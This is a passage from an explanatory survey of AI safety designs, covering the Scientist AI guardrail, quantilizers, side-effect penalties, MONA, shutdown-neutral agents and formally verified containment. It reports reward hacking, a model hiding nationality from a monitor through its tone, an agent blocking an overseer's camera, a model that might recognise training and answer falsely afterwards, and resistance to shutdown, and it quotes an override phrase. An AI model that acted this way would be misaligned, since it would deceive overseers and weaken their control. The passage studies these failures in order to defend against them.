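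### One query through the pipeline

LawZero illustrates the finished system with the example of a user who wants to know whether a recipe for a deadly toxin will work. In the steps below, the 55% and 30% figures are LawZero's, and the other numbers are invented.

1. The user submits the statement "If I do X, Y and Z, then I will produce at least 5 grams of the toxin." If the user adds "ignore all previous instructions", the system treats this only as a record that someone wrote those words.
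2. The explainer suggests a hidden fact that matters, such as whether step Y gives a stable product. Q puts the chance of this at 60%. It estimates that the recipe works 85% of the time if the product is stable and 10% of the time if it isn't. The answer is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55, or 55%.
3. The "scaffold", which is ordinary software around the predictor, does not release this answer yet. It asks Q how likely a harm specified by the designers would be if the system released the answer, and how likely it would be if the system released nothing. Q estimates 30% and 5%.
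4. The scaffold calculates the excess harm in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The excess is logit(0.30) − logit(0.05), or about 2.1.
5. If the excess reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the 55% and returns "noprediction".

An excess of 2.1 means that releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about eight. The guardrail therefore measures relative risk. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000 scores about the same as the toxin recipe. One that raises it from 50% to 60% scores only 0.4, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though it adds ten percentage points to the risk. Designers could lower α or add a second limit on the absolute increase. They also have to decide what counts as harm, a question Bengio and colleagues call very difficult and leave unresolved.

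LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This may be true of Q's estimates, but the guardrail still gives up some usefulness for safety, because it would also block a toxicologist with a good reason to ask about the recipe.

### The safety theorem

The guardrail relies on the predictor it guards, so if the predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail will release answers it should withhold. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm often enough to cause a disaster.

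They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem says that at every step of training

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ K · ρ.

To define ρ, they sort all possible predictors into bands, so that predictors in the same band have nearly the same error J. Then ρ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and K is the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. If ρ were one in a billion and K were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

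The proof takes a few lines, so the theorem is only as convincing as the argument that ρ and K are small.

The argument that ρ is small is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the system as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The guardrail would have to make the wrong call 10,000 times. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

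0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a neural network's errors on similar questions tend to occur together. A single mistaken pattern, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 had learned that pattern, ρ would be at least 0.001. Stacked safeguards have the same problem, since their failures also tend to occur together. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be so rare if the harmful errors are of a kind common within a band.

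The assumption looks even weaker when the predictor checks another AI's actions, as in the chatbot example. An untrained network that answers everything with about 50% would estimate nearly the same harm whether the scaffold allowed an action or blocked it, so a guardrail that responds only to the difference between those estimates would allow almost everything. Many predictors would be dangerous guardrails before training, and because ρ comes from the worst band, the bound could become useless. Nobody would deploy an untrained guardrail, though, and a more detailed bound in the paper's appendix, which treats each band separately, might avoid the problem.

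The argument that K is small depends on consequence invariance. Because training never rewards a predictor for its effects, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. They could still become more common if they happened to share some feature that training does favour.

No one can calculate ρ or K directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that ρ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

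Safety also requires the guardrail to be good enough when Q is perfect. The guardrail judges one answer at a time, and many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious harm. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added up, the total increase would be 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150. Bengio and colleagues say developers must separately check or assume that this does not happen.

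The theorem also does not cover manipulation of the training data or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for a flood warning. It does not cover misuse of correct answers either. To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and bar the public from asking how an agent would behave, since asking "what would an expert chemist do here?" is a way to get instructions.

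The theorem also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. A short script could query Q for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carry it out, so this tool can be turned into an agent as easily as other tools.

### Whether competence needs goals

A very capable AI may need to run experiments, look things up and adapt to what it finds, all of which seem to require goals. Gwern argues that systems learn faster when they choose their own data, which also suggests that a very capable AI may need goals.

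Bengio and colleagues reply that some part of the system can act without the predictor having goals. The scaffold can search databases or run simulations, following rules that people can read. New documents go through the same conversion as the training data before Q uses them. If a trained component chooses the searches, its training should reward it for making Q more accurate, not for changing anything in the outside world.

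This answers much of Gwern's point. A scaffold could use the predictor to find which measurement would most reduce uncertainty about a melting point, have a laboratory take it, and repeat. The whole system would then have a goal, but a narrow one written in code that people can inspect.

The design forbids training the predictor by trial and error on the results of its own actions, which is how current agents gained much of their skill at long tasks. So a system like Scientist AI could plausibly match them at judging hypotheses but lag behind at carrying out a project over several days. LawZero has not yet shown that it can do either. Bengio and colleagues argue that Q could in principle retain everything an ordinary language model can predict, but they have not tested this.

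Goals that arise inside the predictor are harder to rule out. To predict a chess champion's next move, Q has to work out which moves are good, so it needs something like the champion's ability to plan. Q can predict a plan without pursuing it, just as a detective can work out a burglar's next target without wanting to rob it. But once a network can plan, training might accidentally lead it to use this ability to choose its own answers. AI safety researchers call the result an inner optimiser.

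Bengio and colleagues offer two replies. First, the explainer's reasons must be in ordinary language and Q must assign them consistent probabilities, so a hidden plan should either show up in the reasons or make them inconsistent. Second, an inner optimiser would have to give wrong answers about harm, which would increase J.

The second reply depends on how often training asks about harm. Suppose 1% of training questions concern safety and an inner optimiser answers one in 1,000 of those falsely. Only one training question in 100,000 would get such a false answer, so the penalty could be very small. The design requires safety questions to have a "non-negligible" weight in training but does not specify how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of drawing them out.

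Experiments on existing language models give another reason for caution. LawZero reports that models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these disturbances, dropout, in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognise that it is in training. An inner optimiser with this ability could give accurate answers in training and false ones afterwards. The experiments used ordinary language models, so the result does not show that a Scientist AI would have an inner optimiser.

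### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts already affect what they predict. *Making a Murderer*, by Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, examines software that courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The estimate can influence the sentence and so change how the defendant later behaves, which may help make the estimate true or false.

Scientist AI deals with this by asking hypothetical questions. The scaffold looks for an answer q that would still be right once the system had announced it:

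q = Q(y | x, if the system announces q).

In the bank example, both 10% and 99% meet this condition, because announcing either figure gives the bank that chance of failing. The scaffold must choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the answer that leads to less harm. Q estimates the harm for this rule, but its training never rewards it for the outcome.

Sometimes no answer meets the condition. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 20%. If the forecast is lower, they all take the road and the real chance is 80%. Whatever the forecast, the drivers' reactions make it wrong. The scaffold would then pick 50%, the forecast with the smallest error, which is still 30 percentage points.

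This seems to remove the incentive to cause a bank run, but it makes accurate prediction harder. The training data show what happened after the announcements people made, but seldom what would have happened after different ones. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering these hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how much a predictor could learn from them about a panic among real depositors.

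The scaffold's choice also gives its designers some influence over events. If its rule is to always choose the less harmful answer, it will give 10% whenever that forecast could keep the bank safe. If depositors learned of the rule, they might stop trusting the forecast, and 10% would no longer be accurate. People can at least read and dispute the rule, unlike a preference hidden in a network.

### Converting the data

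Bengio and colleagues say what the converted data must be like but give no algorithm for producing them. The conversion program would have to process much of the text that people have written and identify who is claiming what. It can treat doubtful cases as claims, which is safer than labelling a false statement as a fact, because the predictor would take that statement as certain. If developers used an existing language model for the conversion, that model's errors could cause such mislabelling.

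Even a perfect conversion might not be enough. Outside mathematics and science, very few records would be in the form of facts, so Q would have to learn what "x is true" means almost entirely from records of people saying x. It might instead learn that the phrase means "well-informed people would say x". Both meanings fit nearly all the records and differ only where well-informed people are wrong. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress, but a bacterium causes many of them. A predictor trained then that had learned the wrong meaning would have reported the consensus as the truth, without any intention to deceive.

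Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the right meaning because it explains the data more simply. One fact about the world can explain what thousands of people say in different languages, as well as measurements and experimental results. If the data include medical trials and laboratory results, the bacterium explains them better than the doctors' opinions do. This argument is reasonable where such measurements exist, but weaker for subjects such as people's private intentions, which nobody can observe directly. Bengio and colleagues describe their claims about meaning as premises to test, for instance by checking whether Q separates "x" from "someone said x" and whether it gives the same answer when the wording changes.

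Testing the full design will be expensive. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train it from scratch. Training a leading system that way costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had since donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Researchers could learn something more cheaply by retraining an existing language model on converted data, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. However, such a model might keep goals it had already learned from ordinary text, so the experiment would test accuracy better than safety.

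The July paper reports no experiments, and LawZero does not appear to have published results from a working Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing each component at increasing scales. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that would block harmful actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini. Researchers could measure how many known harmful actions such a guardrail catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. Good results would show the predictor is useful but leave the values of ρ and K unknown.

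## Agents that pursue their goals only so far

Other designs keep the agent and its goal, but limit how hard it pursues the goal, how far ahead it plans or how widely it acts. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give an agent a rough substitute, such as a score to maximise. One system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. A developer who noticed this could fix it by changing the score. Limiting how the agent pursues the score is meant to prevent such failures even when nobody notices them.

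### Picking from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed one such agent, the quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer needs a "base distribution", a set of actions weighted by how likely they are in ordinary behaviour, such as a person's. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. When q is 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

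No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So, whatever the harm is,

expected harm(quantilizer) ≤ (1/q) · expected harm(ordinary behaviour).

Suppose there are a million equally likely ordinary actions, one of which causes a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 actions with the highest scores. If the disastrous action is among them, the chance of picking it is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million risk of ordinary behaviour. If it isn't, the chance is zero. A maximiser would pick the disastrous action every time if it had the highest score. Taylor also showed that no other strategy does better while keeping expected harm this low (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

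The random choice matters because an agent that always took the action at exactly the 99th percentile would avoid the strangest options, but if that action happened to be disastrous, it would take it every time. In the forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, one commenter accepts a fixed choice where most of the danger lies in the most extreme actions, as it might for a robot stacking blocks. A fixed choice is less useful for curing cancer, which would require something that people hardly ever do.

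An agent that only has to do well enough might still build a maximiser to do the work for it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if people rarely do it, because the action would then have a low probability in the base distribution. That argument was stronger in 2015, when few people had a powerful AI agent to hand a task to.

### One choice or many

The bound becomes much weaker if the agent chooses afresh at each step. Suppose a disaster takes two particular actions in a row, each with a one in 1,000 chance in ordinary behaviour, so the chance of both is again one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each action 100 times as likely, or one in ten. The chance of both is then one in 100. Over T steps the limit on the increase is

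(1/q)^T,

which is 10,000 for two steps and a million for three. By the third step, the bound allows a one in a million disaster to become certain.

If the agent instead ranks whole plans and picks one from the best 1%, the limit stays at 100 however many steps each plan has. But the agent also loses a lot of ability. Its plan will be about as good as the best an ordinary person might manage in a hundred tries, whereas picking from the best 1% at each of three steps can produce a plan that ordinary behaviour would produce only once in a million tries.

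An agent can choose step by step and still keep the tighter bound if the harms from separate steps add up and don't depend on how the steps combine. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extended this idea to problems where each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. However, some of the worst failures come from combinations of steps. The cost-cutting agent described earlier did its damage by finding a password, logging in with it and then deleting backups, and the first two steps did little harm by themselves.

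### Tests of quantilizers

The guarantee also depends on how the score differs from what the designer wants. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits an action's true value into the score and a hidden part. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden part can make an action much worse than its score suggests, but not much better. If hidden benefits can also be large, the guarantee can fail. Suppose half of ordinary decisions do great hidden good and the other half do equally great hidden harm. The good and harm cancel out on average, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless, but a quantilizer might pick only from the harmful half.

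Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training them on the best-scoring human demonstrations:

- In Mountain Car, a car that sat between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being further to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning forwards.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the ordinary game score, but the designer did not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

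The maximisers exploited the score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, for example, and the robot leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilizers always did better than the maximisers, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, one of the tasks where imitation did better, so it was a poor guide to where quantilizing would help.

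### Language models as the source of ordinary behaviour

Nobody can list everything a sensible person might do, so the base distribution would probably have to come from a model trained to imitate people. Language models are an obvious candidate, which Adam Jermyn discussed in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01, a developer could have the model write 100 plans and use the best. But to get results that no living biologist could produce, the developer would have to select ever less likely outputs, and one of these might come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing such a model increases its danger about as much as its power. A commenter replied that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than a maximiser when ordinary behaviour is safe and the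 task needs only light selection.

Developers do something very similar to quantilizing when they sample N answers from a language model and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. This "best-of-N" method makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that as N grows, the chosen answers can get worse because the method picks ones that the scoring model rates too highly by mistake. It therefore tests a different kind of caution, which lowers an answer's score when the scoring model's rating is uncertain.

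A prompt can also act as a hidden form of selection. Carey has pointed out that a language model responding to an unusual prompt behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a person would have written that prompt. If people would write it one time in a billion, the bound barely limits harm, because it allows harm to be a billion times as likely as in ordinary text.

Even with a sensible q, the bound is relative to the imitator's behavior, which may differ from people's. Suppose people would never take some harmful action, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule it out and assigns it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take that action 1 time in 100.

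Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a more general form of this problem in how developers train language models. Developers commonly reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) and β(a) are the chances that the trained model and the base model give to an action a. It is high when the trained model often does things that the base model would almost never do.

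Suppose an ideal imitator considers every computer program that could explain human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, then switches to maximising reward. The data cannot rule out this second program, because the event has never happened. If describing the switch takes 50 extra bits, the second program gets at least 2^−50 times the weight of the first. An agent could wait for the event and maximise its reward from then on, incurring a total penalty of only about 50 bits. More data about people barely helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet.

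A quantilizer that makes only one choice is stricter than this penalty. With q = 0.01, it can move at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, away from the base distribution, so it would have almost no chance of following the switch. But if it makes eight separate choices, it can move up to 53 bits, which is enough to follow the switch.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a language model with a penalty for moving away from Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open model. As they had predicted, the trained model exploited the fact that Mixtral rarely gives simple behaviour a very low probability. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, instead of giving some weight to everything people might do. Nobody yet knows how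 to build one efficiently.

### Penalising side effects

A different approach allows the agent to look for the best action but charges it for changing too much. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli measured change by how an action affects the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the agent maximises

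R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on the i-th of n auxiliary goals if it pursued that goal afterwards. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1.0 by shoving a crate into a corner, where it will stay stuck, or 0.9 by going around it. Trapping the crate lowers the value of one auxiliary goal from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the other unchanged, so the average change is 0.3. Going around the crate changes neither. If λ is 1, the penalty reduces the reward for shoving the crate to 0.7, so the robot takes the detour. The formula also penalises increases in Q, which discourages the agent from gaining money, computing power or other resources that would help with almost any goal.

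Turner and his co-authors tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent avoided pushing a box into a place where it would be stuck. In another, the agent could have earned its reward by disabling an off switch, but did not. The auxiliary goals did not have to reflect anything people cared about, and even randomly generated ones produced cautious behaviour. In later work on SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, an agent with a single random auxiliary goal avoided many side effects but performed modestly worse.

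Stuart Armstrong objected that an agent could get around the penalty by building a second agent, which would change the world freely while keeping the first agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals the same. One reply is that building the second agent would itself change what the first could achieve, so a large enough λ might prevent it. But the first agent might be penalized only once, while it could keep benefiting from the second agent indefinitely.

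A large λ also discourages useful actions. A cure for cancer would change what almost everyone could do, and the penalty would apply to this change as it would to a harmful one. Turner and his co-authors suggested starting with a large λ and reducing it until the agent does something useful, which is sensible if the first useful behaviour is also safe. Their tests did not involve language models. To use the formula with one, a developer would have to estimate what the model could achieve towards each auxiliary goal after every action, and decide what "doing nothing" means for an agent in the middle of a conversation or a financial transaction.

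### Training that looks one step ahead

Google DeepMind's method, MONA, limits how far ahead an agent's training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, adds up the rewards from the present step and all later ones:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …,

where γ is a discount on later rewards. An early action that makes a later cheat possible therefore gets credit for the cheat. MONA trains each action only on

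r₁ + approval₁,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what actually happens. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, contrast this with patching, which works only if an overseer can recognise bad behaviour when it occurs. The method resembles LawZero's consequence invariance, but it applies to agents.

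Two of the three MONA experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The tests had to be correct, but the model earned nothing extra for making them thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1.0, and the code then earns 1.0 with easy tests but 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, which total 2.0 against 1.6 for thorough ones (ignoring the discount). MONA counts only the reward for the tests themselves when training that step, and because this is 1.0 in both cases, it favours neither.

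Much the same thing happened in the experiment. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect code. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

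In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

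In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality. So the monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. The model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that tendency shaped what it learned.

The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first of two boxes. When the agent was trained to maximize reward over enough future steps, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped, even when the overseer's approval was somewhat inaccurate.

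The overseer must not base its approval on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the approval depended on how well that decision turned out. The model learned to cheat again by passing the nationality to the copy through its tone.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that looks up the expected answers. It could also learn to persuade the overseer that a bad action is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect. They advise designers to make each step as large as an overseer can still judge accurately. They acknowledge that a model could still cheat over many steps because of goals it acquired elsewhere in its training.

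The method also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that looked like a mistake to experts, and MONA would have made that move hard or impossible to learn. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks did not yet justify its drawbacks. Their experiments with language models had only two steps each, so it is hard to know how well an overseer could guide an agent through several hundred.

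### Agents that do not resist shutdown

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed removing this reason with a condition on the agent's preferences called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. The agent may prefer one ten-hour trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-hour trajectory and a one-hour one.

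Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose tea if it comes with a free biscuit, but someone who has no preference between two very different careers probably won't choose one because it pays $10 more. Thornley wants the agent to have no preference, in this sense, between trajectories of different lengths, so that no extra reward for running longer would make it prefer a longer one.

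*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trained agents in grid worlds to behave like this. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. An ordinary agent would always press the button if that led to more coins. The researchers used a reward called DReST, which shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. In simplified form it is

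λⁿ · (c/m),

where c is the number of coins collected, m is the most the agent could have collected in a game of that length, and n is how many times it has already chosen that length in a series of games. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has already chosen the long game twice, a perfect long game earns 0.81, while a first perfect short game earns 1. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

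The researchers scored each agent on two measures. "Neutrality" is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length, and "usefulness" measures how well the agent does given the length it chose. Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both.

Thornley argues that an agent can be safe even if it presses the button half the time, because resisting shutdown in the real world nearly always requires a sacrifice that such an agent would not make. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proved that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to ignore how likely each length is when it compares its options.

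Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of a short run worth 2 and a 50% chance of a long run worth 5. By putting some effort into blocking its off switch, it could raise the chance of a long run to 90%, but each run would then be worth 1 less. An ordinary agent blocks the switch because doing so raises the expected value from 3.5 to 3.7. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking the switch lowers the short run from 2 to 1 and the long run from 5 to 4, so it leaves the switch alone. It would not have this reason to leave the switch alone if blocking it took no effort or helped with the task.

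The design also doesn't prevent harm before someone uses the switch. Its main benefit is that people can still stop the agent and correct it, which patching depends on. Dung and Mai suggest keeping the method in reserve, in case resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem in systems trained the usual way.

The grid-world results show that training can produce the right pattern of choices in a simple setting. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, which already have habits from pre-training and may treat a choice between game lengths as unrelated to their own shutdown. Researchers could check this by training a language model with DReST and then applying the method in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of an agent's work into tests of how it responds to shutdown.

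## Provable limits on actions around an unrestricted model

Most designs for cautious agents depend on training, and it is hard to confirm that a large language model has learned the behaviour its developers wanted. A different approach leaves the model unchanged and lets it propose any action, but uses ordinary software to control which actions take effect. Engineers can read that software and sometimes prove theorems about it, so they can know much more about the limit than about the model.

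How much can be proved depends on the goal. Proving that an agent cannot open files outside one folder is far easier than proving that nothing it does will harm anyone.

### Proving that outcomes are safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets the more ambitious goal of proving that a system's effects stay within a safety specification, or putting an upper limit on the chance of a violation. A verifier does this using a world model.

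Suppose an AI system decides how much water a dam releases each day. The world model could be

level tomorrow = level today + inflow − release,

with an inflow of anywhere from 0 to 10 units. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. The verifier then accepts a release only if

level today + 10 − release ≤ 100.

Suppose an AI system decides how much water a dam releases each day, and a check rejects any release that could let the dam overflow, assuming that at most 10 units flow in per day. When the level is 95, the check rejects a release of 3 units, which could leave the level at 102, and accepts a release of 6. The AI system can be a complete black box, because the check applies only to its decisions, not to how it reached them. But if a storm brings 14 units in a day, the level reaches 103 even after a release of 6, and the dam overflows because the proof's assumption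 about inflow was false, even though the proof contains no mistake.

If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a 0.1% chance of error each day, the chance of a year without error is only about 69%. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs either an extremely accurate model or people who keep correcting it.

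The scheme ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics higher still. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Specifications vary just as widely. Engineers routinely write them for narrow properties, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which nobody has.

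One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. It also argues that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. This last reply is less convincing, because a verifier needs a model that people can audit, and a system could predict events well without providing one.

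The problem is greatest where people are involved, because it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both understandable and very accurate. The proposed solution is to allow for a set of possible behaviours, as the dam model allows for a range of inflows. This works if some action is safe whatever people do. It doesn't work for advice, because someone might do almost anything after reading a message. LawZero's guardrail avoids this difficulty by using a trained predictor to estimate the harm, but the guarantee then depends on the predictor.

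### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a research programme on these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent operate only within agreed limits. Leading AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would then check the results. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one application, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

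Dalrymple also wanted rival powers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. He argued that they might do so if the work took less than 15 years and provided more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how the agency abandoned part of this plan. ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper when Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. He now expected ordinary leading models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. After ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, they cancelled that work.

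In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann gives two reasons for its change of direction. Leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

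The work now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between facilities such as power stations and waterworks. A good precedent is HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Neither reason involves a gatekeeper failing a test. Faster progress in AI even makes verification easier, because models can write proofs. But a verified firewall that protects a power station from attackers who use AI does not limit what an AI system may do. ARIA still hopes to certify automated control in fields such as energy and transport, but it no longer assumes that a successful demonstration would lead governments to require gatekeepers.

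### Proving that actions are impossible

Moon and Varshney's "containment verification" proves that an agent's framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file, never carries out an action that breaks its rules. Proving this narrower claim avoids most of the difficulty of modelling the world.

The method begins with a fixed list of the types of action that the framework accepts. The proof then treats the model as a "havoc oracle", a procedure that could return any action of those types at any moment. If Π stands for the policy, the theorem is that for every possible sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … and every step i,

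Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds,

where sᵢ is the state of the framework before the action, eᵢ is the effect it produces and sᵢ₊₁ is the state afterwards.

Moon and Varshney prove this in two stages. They first prove that a simplified description of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that each step of a more detailed description matches a step of the simplified one. The proof allows for the worst action at every step, so it holds however intelligent the AI model is, an advantage few other safeguards have.

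Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework. The policy let an agent read files only inside its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. If the model outputs a request to read a file elsewhere, the framework rejects it without reading the file. AI agents wrote the specifications and proofs, and a proof checker needed at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, only the permitted ones took effect. Moon and Varshney did not measure how many useful tasks an agent could still complete under the policy.

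The guarantee weakens as the list of allowed actions gets broader. PocketFlow's list has only four types of action. If one of them were "run any command on this computer", the proof would still be valid but would rule out almost nothing. This is a serious drawback for coding agents, which need to run many kinds of commands to be useful.

### One email request through CaMeL

An agent often needs to take an action, such as sending an email, that is safe in one case and harmful in another. A list of permitted actions must allow both or neither. The danger is greatest when the agent reads text from strangers, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page and the model may follow them, which security researchers call prompt injection.

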